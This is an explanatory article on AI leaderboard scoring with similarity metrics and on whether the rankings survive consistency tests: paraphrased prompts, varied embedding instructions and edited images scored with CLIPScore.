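# Leaderboard rankings based on similarity metrics, and whether they survive tests of consistent behaviour across prompts

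## How leaderboards score systems and what a consistency test adds

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks shared by all the systems. Many leaderboards score an output by how close it comes to a reference, which may be a stored answer, a human-written summary, an earlier picture, or the spread of answers from a group of people. Readers tend to treat the ranking as a measure of ability. A consistency test instead checks whether a system gives the same answer when the tester changes a detail that should make no difference, such as the phrasing of a question. Other consistency tests change something that should matter, to see whether the answer changes. A system can do well on either the leaderboard or the consistency test and badly on the other.

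### From many outputs to one rank

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a leaderboard in current use. The firm, an independent tester of AI models, runs each model through nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter of the final score. Scoring methods differ between evaluations. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 open questions worth 10% of the final score, a second model checks whether the answer matches the correct one. Some coding tasks are graded pass or fail with a suite of software tests. For one set of office projects, judge models compare two submissions and pick the better one. The leaderboard ranks models by the weighted average of these results, a single number that summarizes thousands of outputs.

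Averaging is one way to combine scores across tasks, and other rules can rank the same models differently. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a leaderboard as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Suppose model X scores 95, 60 and 60 on three tasks and model Y scores 70, 65 and 65. X leads on the arithmetic mean, by 71.7 to 66.7. Y leads under pairwise majority, which places a model above any rival that it beats on most tasks. A Borda count gives a model one point on each task for every rival ranked below it, then adds up the points. *MMTEB* (2025), a large benchmark for text embeddings, ranks models this way.

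Some leaderboards rank models by preference, using neither reference answers nor the similarity metrics described below. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), LM Arena collects head-to-head comparisons between models and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses.

Artificial Analysis tests every model with consistent prompting and the same grading criteria. This makes the comparison fair on those prompts, but it does not show how the models would rank on others. Several of the nine evaluations ask each question three or five times and pool the results. This averages out run-to-run variation, meaning differences between answers to an identical prompt, but it does not test the effect of rewording the question because the wording stays fixed.

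### Similarity metrics, from exact match to distributions

Exact match is the strictest metric. *Cell2Text* (2025), a paper on a model that describes biological cells in words, defines it as 1 if the output equals the reference character for character and 0 otherwise, averaged over the dataset. Accuracy against an answer key works the same way with a shorter reference, often a single letter. Both are similarity metrics that allow only two degrees of closeness, so the term "similarity metric" covers multiple-choice exams as well as summaries and pictures. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark suite known as HELM, instead uses "accuracy" as the umbrella term for exact match, word overlap and several other scores.

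Word-overlap metrics give partial credit. They count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the output. ROUGE-L looks instead for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU, which researchers devised for machine translation, starts from the output and takes the share of its n-grams that occur in the reference. As *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, BLEU then applies a penalty to discourage overly short texts. In symbols,

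BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₖ log pₖ),

where pₖ is the share for runs of k words, wₖ its weight, and BP the brevity penalty.

These counts can score a false answer above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "Paris is the capital of France". The output "The capital of France is Paris" is correct but scores 0 on exact match. Its ROUGE-L recall is 0.67, because the longest sequence it shares with the reference, "the capital of France", covers four of the reference's six words. The false output "Lyon is the capital of France" has a higher ROUGE-L recall, 0.83, because five of the six words match in order.

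Embedding metrics try to get past the words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, computed so that closeness between lists stands for closeness in meaning. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides the result by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. BERTScore applies the idea to tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model takes in as single units. As *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) describes, it pairs each token of the output with its closest token in the reference and averages the cosines to get precision, does the same from the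 reference's side to get recall, then combines the two. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, point out that two answers can be similar in meaning but still inconsistent.

Sometimes the reference is a population. If 70% of people choose "yes" on a survey question and 30% "no", a system that imitates people ought to reproduce the split, and no single answer is right. One measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

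KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero when the two distributions coincide. With people at 70/30 and a system at 50/50 it comes to about 0.082 using natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives 0.087, so the measure depends on which distribution serves as the reference. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. The same mathematics can compare a system with itself: Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use both divergences in training, to pull together a model's answer distributions under different phrasings of one question.

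### What a consistency test changes

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed from software engineering the practice of testing a program by what it does, without looking inside. They argued that a leaderboard's single aggregate score makes it hard to find where a model fails. Their method, CheckList, includes two kinds of test that later work has kept: invariance tests, which change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, and directional tests, which change it in a way that should move the answer in a known way.

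In one of their tasks, the model had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. If a tester changes a name in both questions, the model's answer should stay the same. If the tester changes it in only one, the questions concern different people, and the model should call them different. A version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had 91.3% accuracy on the standard data. It failed 9.4% of the tests with the name changed in both questions and 30.1% of those with the name changed in one. The systems are old, but the test design is still useful, partly because neither test needs an answer key. The tester only has to compare the model's answers with one another and with the expected effect of the edit.

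*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tested both ideas, calling them invariance and equivariance, and scored each model by its worst result across the versions of an item. A program can easily add typos and capital letters, so invariance tests ran on most of the question-answering and classification tasks. There was no general procedure for making edits that change the correct answer, and equivariance tests covered only two datasets.

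*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which differences in context, order, formatting and wording changed performance. These four cover most of what testers vary.

A change of wording turns "Homeland premiered on" into "Homeland originally aired on", an example from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021). The same television channel should complete both sentences. A change of format alters only the layout or typography, as when "What is the capital of France" becomes "What Is The Capital Of France". A change of order might list Rome before Paris among the options of a multiple-choice question, which changes the correct letter but not the correct city. A change of surrounding context adds material around the task, such as an opening remark that the user is really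 eager to know the answer.

The format and context examples come from *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which presents an IBM software tool with a catalogue of 68 such edits in 11 families. Tran explains that trivial edits can matter because a language model receives tokens, not letters or meanings, and a doubled space or a capital letter can change the token sequence without a human reader noticing.

Claims that an edit preserves meaning need evidence. *Brittlebench* (2026) requires that the expected answer stay the same and that no information needed to reach it be lost. Tran used an AI judge, a model that grades text, to compare originals with edited versions. It rated the meaning as the same for all formatting edits and for 74% of word-level edits such as typos and synonyms, though on a corpus of only six inputs. One item in Kostić and colleagues shows how a synonym can spoil a question. The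 original asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The reworded version offers "Ladder of necessities" instead. The phrases are near-synonyms, but only the first is the name of Maslow's theory, so a model could know the theory and still miss the reworded item.

### Counting agreement

The simplest count of consistency uses exact agreement. Given n wordings of a question there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of wordings, and Elazar and colleagues take the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer:

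agreement = (pairs with the same answer) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Suppose a model is asked to name the channel for a television series in four different wordings, and answers NBC, NBC, NBC and ABC. Only the three pairs of NBC answers match, out of six possible pairs, so one different answer reduces agreement from 100% to 50%. Longer answers rarely match word for word, so Raj and colleagues check whether they have equivalent meanings instead of whether they are identical.

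The consistency formula doesn't use the correct answers, so it can distinguish systems with equal accuracy. For example, suppose three systems answer ten multiple-choice questions, each asked in two wordings. System A gets the same eight right both times. System B also gets eight right each time, but only six of those questions are the same. System C always picks the first option, which is correct on two questions.

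| System | Right, first wording | Right, second wording | Right in both | Changes between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A and B both score 80% on either wording, so a leaderboard would show a tie. But B changes between right and wrong on four questions in ten. When the wording changes, it loses two and gains two others, which leaves its average the same. Tran reports the same cancellation in real models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", changed around fifty answers on each model but left net accuracy almost unchanged.

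B's exact agreement is 60%. A's is between 80% and 100%, because on each of the two questions it misses, A might give the same wrong answer twice or two different ones, and its accuracy would be the same either way. Hejabi and colleagues cite a similar argument by Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) that the spread of accuracy across prompt templates does not distinguish a model that is consistently wrong from one whose wrong answers vary.

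Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, avoid this issue by counting a pair as consistent when both answers are right or both are wrong. By this measure, A scores 100% and B scores 60%. A system with an independent 80% chance of being right each time, whatever the question or phrasing, would be right twice or wrong twice on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Ten questions are too few to distinguish B from such a system.

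System C scores 100% for agreement. Elazar and colleagues tested a similar baseline, which always gives the most common answer for the type of fact in question. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, while BERT-large, the most consistent of their language models, scored 61.1% and 48.1%. Because high consistency alone doesn't show competence, the same paper offers a stricter score that counts an item only if the model answers it correctly under every wording. By that standard A gets 80%, B 60% and C 20%. C would also fail a directional test, because its choice doesn't change when the question does, and a test that shuffles the options, because it always picks the first one. Readers therefore need to know what the testers varied in order to interpret a high consistency score.

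Many papers report a flip rate instead. A flip is a change in a system's answer after an edit that should not affect it. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, defines the flip rate as the share of edited items whose answer differs from the answer to the original. It also reports the share of images with at least one flip, which can be much higher. If a tester makes five edits to each of ten images, and one edit per image changes the answer, the flip rate is 20% but the share of images with at least one flip is 100%.

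Some flips would happen even without an edit. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, and Raj and colleagues found that the method of choosing words contributed more to inconsistency than anything else they examined. Kostić and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make outputs as repeatable as they could. Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends otherwise. For a model run this way, a tester also needs to run the unedited prompt several times to measure how often flips occur without an edit, because only flips above that rate count against the model's handling of the edit.

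### Comparing two orders of the same systems

Agreement and flip rates describe one system at a time. To find out whether a leaderboard itself has changed, researchers rank the systems once on the original items and once on the edited ones, and compute a rank correlation between the two orders. The most common choice is Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

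tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (all pairs).

Five systems make ten pairs. If only two neighbours swap places, nine pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and a complete reversal gives −1.

The same value of tau allows more reversed pairs in a longer table. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that build data dashboards, ranks eight models, which make 28 pairs. When the researchers removed one topic at a time, tau against the full ranking never fell below 0.857, which corresponds to two reversed pairs, and no model moved more than two places. Kostić and colleagues rank 23 models, which make 253 pairs, and call two rankings strictly equivalent when tau exceeds 0.9 and moderately equivalent when it exceeds 0.8. Their strict threshold allows up to twelve reversed pairs, so the leader could fall from first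 place to thirteenth, with the other models keeping their relative order, and the rankings would still count as strictly equivalent. Tau gives swaps at the top and bottom equal weight, although most readers of a leaderboard look at the top.

A tau below 1 after rewording should also be compared with a baseline, because rankings change with the choice of items. When *DashArena* drew random samples from its 120 tasks, the average tau against the full ranking was 0.810 for samples of 25 tasks and 0.945 for samples of 100. On a small benchmark, a tau of 0.8 between the rankings on original and reworded items may reflect little more than chance in which items were chosen.

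Rank correlation can also miss instability entirely. In a table of systems A, B and C, A and B tie at 80% under both wordings and C scores 20%. The ranking is the same under both, even though B switches between right and wrong on 40% of the questions. Conversely, when two systems are only one correct answer apart, they swap places if the leader gets one more question wrong and the other gets one more right.

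## Text embedding leaderboards and the wording of instructions

A text embedding model takes a text and returns its embedding. A search engine can embed its documents in advance, embed each query as it arrives, and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Other programs use embeddings to group texts or train classifiers. People usually compare these models on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the de facto reference leaderboard. Many recent models also take a short written instruction with each text, and MTEB tests only one wording of it per task.

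### How MTEB scores and ranks a model

The current English version has 41 datasets of seven task types, as *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes. One type, semantic textual similarity (STS), consists of sentence pairs that people have rated for closeness in meaning. The main metric, which Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *MTEB*, adopted from earlier work, is the Spearman correlation between those ratings and the model's cosine similarities. Suppose people rate four pairs 5, 4, 2 and 0, and the model's cosines for them are 0.91, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.60. The model has the middle two pairs the wrong way round. With d for the difference between a pair's two ranks and n for the number of pairs,

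rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

According to *bge-large-en-v1.5*, the documentation page for one of the Beijing Academy of AI's BGE embedding models, BGE cosines tend to fall between about 0.6 and 1, so a value above 0.5 does not indicate that two texts are similar. This does not lower a model's STS score, because only the order of the cosines counts.

In retrieval tasks, the model ranks documents by their cosine similarity to a query, and the score depends on how many of the first ten are relevant and how high those rank. In classification tasks, the score is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the embeddings.

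MTEB publishes average scores, but *MMTEB*, its multilingual expansion, ranks models by Borda count, and the two methods can order models differently. On the main multilingual benchmark, multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth with 830 points, above multilingual-e5-small with 784, although its average score is lower (52.0 against 55.5). A Borda count uses only the order of the models on each task, so losing badly on a few tasks lowers a model's rank no more than losing narrowly to the same rivals.

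### Why models take an instruction, and why MTEB tests one

Two enthusiastic reviews of different films should have similar embeddings if a program sorts reviews by sentiment, but not if it sorts them by film. *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) addressed this by adding to the input an instruction that names the subject area, type of text and purpose. The smaller version of its model, INSTRUCTOR, scored 3.4% above the best earlier model across 70 datasets. In *MMTEB*, a version of multilingual-e5-large trained with instructions averaged 63.2 over 132 tasks, against 58.6 for the version trained without them. Many of those tasks used a generic instruction that had not been tuned to the model.

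MTEB fixes the wording partly so that others can repeat a result. MTEB's *Models* describes each model's entry as a reproducible workflow with set prompts. The developer often supplies these prompts. MTEB automatically picks up any in a model's own configuration, according to *Evaluation with MTEB* in the documentation of Sentence Transformers, a widely used software library. Computing time is probably another reason to test only one wording. A model with seven billion parameters took 3.11 hours to run the streamlined English benchmark on a high-end graphics processor, so forty wordings could take five days.

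### Forty wordings per dataset

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested how results vary with the wording of the instruction. They ran six models on eleven English datasets, three each for retrieval, classification and STS, and two for clustering. Three of the models were BGE models (small, base and large). The others were Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (Qwen3-0.6B below), KaLM-embedding-multilingual-mini-instruct (KaLM) and multilingual-e5-large-instruct (e5-large).

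Three language models each wrote 15 instructions per dataset, based on its name, language and task description. The two researchers removed near-duplicates, which left 38 to 45 instructions per dataset, averaging just under eight words. One researcher read 100 of the instructions and found all of them acceptable. As a check, the researchers also wrote ten instructions per task themselves and ran them on the BGE models, with largely similar results.

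Sensitivity here is measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a model's scores across wordings divided by their mean. If a model averages 0.80 on a dataset, a coefficient of 5% means a standard deviation of 0.04. The median coefficient was 2 to 6%, but the BGE models had coefficients as high as 30 to 45% on individual datasets. On FEVER, where the task is to find evidence for or against a factual claim, Qwen3-0.6B scored between 0.853 and 0.890 across all wordings. The large BGE model scored 0.873 with its default instruction and 0.309 with "Text representation for retrieval:".

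On two of the STS datasets, STS14 and STS15, the default wording beat every alternative for all six models. But on STS22, which consists of news articles, it was the worst wording for all three BGE models. The small BGE model scored 0.469 with the default and 0.674 with its best alternative.

### What a choice of wording does to the ranking

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then built leaderboards in which one model gets its best wording on every dataset. In one scenario, the other models keep their default wordings, as would happen if a single developer searched for good instructions before submitting a model. In the second, the other models get their worst wordings. The researchers recomputed each Borda ranking 1,000 times on resampled datasets and instructions. The table gives the mean ranks. Each row in its last two columns comes from a separate leaderboard, in which the model named in that row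 gets its best wordings.

| Model | All on default | Own best, rivals on default | Own best, rivals on worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| BGE large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| BGE base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| BGE small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

When only one developer chooses its instruction wording, the effect is modest. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen write that the large BGE model climbs from fifth to third and overtakes e5-large. In their resampled ranks, however, it moves only from 4.1 to 3.9, and e5-large stays ahead at 3.1. The small and base BGE models gain more, but by passing other BGE models. KaLM, Qwen3-0.6B and e5-large hold the top three places whichever developer chooses. KaLM and Qwen3-0.6B are so close that resampling the datasets can swap them even with every instruction at its default.

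The Borda count helps explain why such large changes in score move the ranks so little. With its best wording on STS22, the small BGE model gains 0.205 but still trails KaLM (0.732) and e5-large (0.690), so it earns no Borda points for narrowing the gap.

Any of the six models can come first if its rivals are run with their worst wordings. On STS14, for example, the small BGE model is last with default instructions, at 0.818, but it wins when the worst wordings bring its five rivals down to between 0.582 and 0.781. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this scenario as an upper bound. No public submission works this way, because contributors set only their own model's prompts. The scenario is closer to a paper in which researchers run the rival models themselves, though even they would have to look for the worst instruction on every dataset.

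Neither scenario shows how much the ranking depends on an ordinary, unselected choice of wording. The experiment in which the researchers drew instructions at random is more useful for that. They report "similar trends" in the ranks but give no rank correlation to show how large the changes were.

### Are developers choosing favourable prompts?

Most models' published MTEB scores were higher than their median score across the alternative wordings. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call the selective reporting of a favourable instruction "prompt hacking" and compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report one that gives a significant result. Prompt hacking can be unintentional, since a developer may publish the prompt that worked best during development.

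A high default score is weak evidence of selection, however. A developer who trains a model with a certain instruction will naturally recommend it, and the model should do better with that instruction than with other phrasings. On the STS datasets, Qwen3-0.6B, KaLM and e5-large all have the same default, "Retrieve semantically similar text". *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) also includes it in a list of MTEB instructions. Such wide use looks more like a convention of the field than the result of separate searches by each developer. The BGE models' default is also their worst prompt on STS22, which would be unlikely if their developer had searched for the best one.

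The generated instructions also often contained odd details, such as the name of the dataset or the language code "eng". On Touché, a dataset of arguments about controversial questions, the small BGE model fell from 0.576 to 0.009 when the instruction included the full title of the research competition behind the dataset, which few users would write. Such wordings lower the median and so make the default instruction's score look inflated.

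### What the BGE models learned to follow

The BGE models showed the most extreme variation, and their training may explain much of it. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *C-Pack* that they used instructions only in the last of three training stages, on a small group of tasks, with a fixed instruction for each task attached to the query. Training without instructions lowered the average score on a Chinese benchmark only from 63.96 to 63.40. For the English models in the study, BAAI documents a single instruction, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:", and advises using it only for search queries.

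This training did not prepare the models for freely worded instructions. Sentence Transformers' *Training with Prompts* states that instructions improve performance as long as developers use them both in training and afterwards. A BGE model whose performance collapses under an unfamiliar instruction is being used outside its documented purpose, which is a different problem from failing on an instruction it was built to follow.

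The BGE default is also unclear. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen list the search sentence as the default on all eleven datasets, including one on the sentiment of tweets. But according to MTEB's *Running the evaluation*, prompts labelled for queries or passages apply only in retrieval and reranking tasks. If MTEB treats the BGE sentence as a query prompt, the published BGE scores on STS and classification come from text with no instruction, and the comparison on those datasets would be between following the developer's advice and ignoring it.

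Training can't be the whole explanation, because e5-large was trained on instructions and its scores also collapsed. With the instruction "Encode this text for retrieval:", which is vague but which a user might well write, it scored 0.131 on FEVER and 0.089 on MIRACL, where the task is to find Wikipedia passages that answer a question. KaLM never fell below 0.79 on FEVER.

All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen caution that larger or commercial models may behave differently. They recommend that leaderboards report results over several prompts, or that developers restrict their models to a few fixed prompts, as in the Jina v5 series.

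### Paraphrasing the texts

In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) varied the test texts, not the instructions. A language model, Gemma-3-27b, paraphrases the MTEB texts during the test, and the embedding model is scored on the paraphrases. Because these differ from run to run, a developer can't tune a model to them in advance. Frank and Afli tested five embedding models on English data, with six runs of paraphrases.

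The average over nine STS datasets fell by 3.9 points out of 100, and the average over seven task types by 2.7. The ranking by average did not change in either case (Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings is 1), but the gaps between models did. On STS, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's lead over the third-placed model, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, shrank from 3.45 points on the original texts to 1.12 on the paraphrases.

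The rankings on single datasets were less stable, and the top model changed on five of the nine STS datasets. On STS12, Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost 14.2 points and dropped from first to third. Someone who picks a model from the overall table would make the same choice either way, but someone who relies on the dataset closest to their application might choose differently.

Larger models were not more robust to paraphrased texts. The Qwen3 embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.2 points on STS, while the versions with 4 and 8 billion lost 5.5 and 5.0. Sensitivity to instructions could depend on size differently, but these results give no reason to expect that scale alone removes the problem.

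Frank and Afli suggest that the models may rely on shortcuts in the wording of familiar test items. Some of the drop could instead come from the paraphrases. An AI judge rated their closeness to the originals at 4.26 out of 5 on average, but the human similarity ratings used as the reference on STS are for the original sentences. If a paraphrase shifts the meaning slightly, a model that tracks the shift correctly can lose points. People checked paraphrases in eight other languages, giving them an average rating of 4.05, but did not check the English ones. Heavier rewording also went with larger drops in a first comparison of three paraphrasing models on one dataset.

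An unchanged order is also more likely with five models than with a full leaderboard. On the original STS data, the first model scored 15.6 points above the last, several times the average drop in score. The top two were only 0.47 points apart before paraphrasing and 0.53 after, close to the standard deviation of about 0.4 between paraphrasing runs.

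## Image-caption similarity scores when the meaning stays the same

Researchers often compare image captioning systems, which write descriptions of pictures, using CLIPScore. This score is a scaled-up cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its caption, so it doesn't need human-written reference captions. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) edited pictures in ways meant to leave the caption equally accurate, and the scores from CLIPScore and four other evaluators typically shifted by 4 to 9%. It is much less clear whether such shifts would reorder a leaderboard, because the researchers estimated that risk without comparing any captioning systems.

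### How CLIPScore works

CLIP is an OpenAI model with one part for images and another for text. Its developers trained it on 400 million pictures and captions from the web, so that a picture and its own caption would have a high cosine and mismatched pairs a low one. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric. The image part divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and produces an embedding v of 512 numbers. The text part takes the caption, with the words "A photo depicts" in front of it, and produces an embedding c of the same length. The score is

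CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0).

In practice the cosines run from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.28 becomes a score of 0.70. A captioning system's score is the average over all its captions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics*, describe CLIP as the standard tool for the reverse task too, checking whether a generated picture fits its prompt.

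Older metrics compare a caption with several written by people. The human-written captions are expensive to collect, and a good caption may use words that none of them contain. Hessel and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.512 between CLIPScore and one set of expert ratings. SPICE, the best of the five metrics then in general use, reached 0.449, and BLEU reached 0.308.

The evidence that CLIPScore ranks whole systems correctly was more limited. It came from 12 entries to a 2015 competition, for which CLIPScore had Spearman correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 with two human measures. CLIPScore also did badly on news photographs, whose captions often name people and events that can't be confirmed from the picture alone. In 65% of cases, it picked the caption that people preferred, compared with 93% for METEOR, a word-matching metric. *CapArena* (2025) found that AI judges agree with human preferences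 on detailed captions better than existing metrics do.

### Editing the picture

Agarwal and colleagues tested five caption evaluators. CLIPScore and PAC-S use CLIP embeddings, UMIC and FLEUR use other vision-language models, and GPT-5 was used as a judge that scored captions from 0 to 10. Each image came from COCO, OpenImages or Objects365 and showed one prominent object. The captions followed simple templates, such as "There is a dog."

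The researchers flipped each picture top to bottom, rotated it by 10 degrees, or cut out the object and moved it within the same background. They measured the change in score as a percentage of the original score and took the median over all pictures. For moved objects, they compared the version with the object at the bottom right to the version with it at the top left.

Vertical flips raised scores by about 6 to 8%, moving the object raised them by 7 to 9%, and rotation raised them by 4 to 6%. The table gives the medians on COCO for these edits and for two changes of adjective.

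| Evaluator | Vertical flip | Object moved | Rotation | "African" | "Expensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | +6.9% | +8.3% | +5.1% | −7.0% | −6.2% |
| PAC-S | +7.0% | +8.7% | +4.4% | −6.3% | −5.8% |
| UMIC | +6.8% | +8.3% | +4.6% | −5.8% | −5.0% |
| FLEUR | +6.6% | +8.4% | +4.8% | −5.2% | −4.6% |
| AI judge | +6.8% | +8.6% | +4.4% | −5.4% | −4.8% |

These shifts are large compared with the effect of real mistakes. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, put errors into captions and measured how far the cosine fell in a closely related version of CLIP. A wrong object lowered it by 0.037 on average, a wrong colour by 0.015 and a wrong count by 0.004. For a caption with a cosine of 0.28, a rise of 6.9% adds 0.019, which is more than the average drop from a wrong colour.

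To check that the edits preserved meaning, Agarwal and colleagues showed 480 pairs of original and edited items to three annotators each. The majority found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of pairs and equally good in 96.6%. These percentages combine all types of edit. Of the 480 pairs, 80 were vertical flips, 40 were moved objects, and the rest were rotations, blurred pictures and changed adjectives. Only 16 pairs lacked a majority for "equally good", so even if all 16 were vertical flips, the majority would still have judged both versions equally good in 64 of the 80 flips.

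The researchers also considered whether scores changed because the edits made the pictures look worse. Blurring the original picture, which removes detail but leaves the object in place, changed scores much less than moving the object did. Cutting and pasting can leave visible traces, so the researchers dropped the 15% of pictures with the strongest signs of editing. CLIPScore's shift for moved objects fell only slightly, from 8.4% to 8.1%.

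The exact sizes of these effects are still open to doubt. Agarwal and colleagues report that mirroring a picture left to right had only a slightly smaller effect than flipping it top to bottom. Wang and colleagues also mirrored panoramic pictures left to right, and treated any change above about 1.8 points, on a scale of 100 times the cosine, as an outlier. That is about 6% for a picture that scores 28, so the typical change must have been smaller, though they used different pictures and a version of CLIP trained on other data. Some of the audit's own figures are also hard to reconcile. The AI judge's shift for moved objects is 8.3 to 8.9% in the main results but 6.6% in the check for traces of editing, before the researchers dropped any pictures. Median CLIPScores range from 0.82 to 0.92 when grouped by object type, but from 0.44 to 0.63 when grouped by object size.

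### Should an upside-down picture keep its score?

The caption "There is a dog" stays true when the picture is turned upside down, so a score meant to measure the caption's accuracy should not change. But CLIP was trained on photographs, which mostly show things upright, so an upside-down dog is a less typical match for the word "dog". Agarwal and colleagues object to the undisclosed effect of this sensitivity to typicality on comparisons between systems, though they do not call the sensitivity itself a defect in CLIP.

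In the audit, all five evaluators gave higher scores when the picture was upside down, which neither view predicts. A measure of accuracy should stay the same, and a measure of typicality should fall. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) reports a fall in scores for the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used. The similarity between a computer model of a frog and descriptions of a frog fell as the frog was turned upside down. That test used a single frog, but the conflicting results make the rise in the audit hard to explain until someone repeats the audit.

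Whether a flip preserves meaning also depends on the caption. Flipping a picture of a lamp above a table vertically puts the lamp below the table, so a caption that describes their positions may no longer fit. The audit's templates mostly avoid such captions. CLIP might not detect the difference anyway. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that swapping the relation in a caption barely changed CLIP's representation of the text, with a cosine similarity of 0.992 between the two versions.

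A stable score could therefore come from a model that cannot detect orientation. Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025), in *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, argue that models should be able to ignore an edit when it is irrelevant and recognise it when it matters. When they gave CLIP edited pictures and 27 descriptions of possible edits, it matched the picture to the right description about 3.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

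### Editing the caption

Captioning systems on a leaderboard describe the same pictures in different words, so the audit's adjective changes are closer to what happens in a real comparison. Relative to a neutral caption, "American" raised CLIPScore by 1.2% and "cheap" by 2.0%, while "African" lowered it by 7.0% and "expensive" by 6.2%.

An adjective adds a claim that the picture may not support, so a lower score could be reasonable. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a picture of an ordinary bed supports neither "American bed" nor "African bed", so both scores should fall by the same amount. This is a good argument if the picture holds no clue to where it was taken, which is harder to guarantee for a photograph of a whole room. They found a similar gap in captions written by people, where those with "African" scored about 5% lower than the same captions with a neutral word instead.

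The researchers suggest that CLIP's text embeddings place some of these adjectives closer to words like "bad" and "ugly", and that this lowers the score. Across seven cultural adjectives, they report a Spearman correlation of about 0.70 (p < 0.01) between an adjective's position on this good-to-bad scale and its effect on CLIPScore. But with only seven adjectives, a correlation of 0.70 is not significant even at the 5% level.

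Word choice could plausibly change a ranking. Suppose a system averages 0.70 and starts writing "expensive" in one caption out of six. If each of those captions scores 6.2% lower, the average falls by about 0.007, enough to lose a narrow lead.

### The risk of a ranking flip

Agarwal and colleagues define the risk of a ranking flip as the probability that two systems change places after an edit that preserves meaning. If system A scores 0.707 and system B scores 0.700, the gap is 0.007, or 0.7% of the scale. Even a large shift, such as 0.05, leaves the ranking unchanged if it affects both scores equally. B overtakes A only if its score rises by at least 0.007 more than A's.

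The appendix estimates this risk from the shifts measured on single image-caption pairs. It draws one shift at random for A (δ) and another for B (δ′), and counts how often B gains enough to overtake:

risk = Pr(δ′ − δ > 0.007).

CLIPScore's result was 36% for moved objects, 28% for vertical flips, 18% for rotation, 16% for cultural adjectives and 12% for economic ones. The "up to 37%" in the paper's abstract is the figure for PAC-S with moved objects, the highest of 25 combinations of evaluator and edit. The median is 16%, and the lowest is 7%.

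Even these figures probably overstate the risk to a leaderboard, because the calculation treats the two shifts as independent. When someone edits a picture, the scores of two captions for it are likely to rise or fall together. If the shifts are roughly normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, a risk of 37% falls to about 23%.

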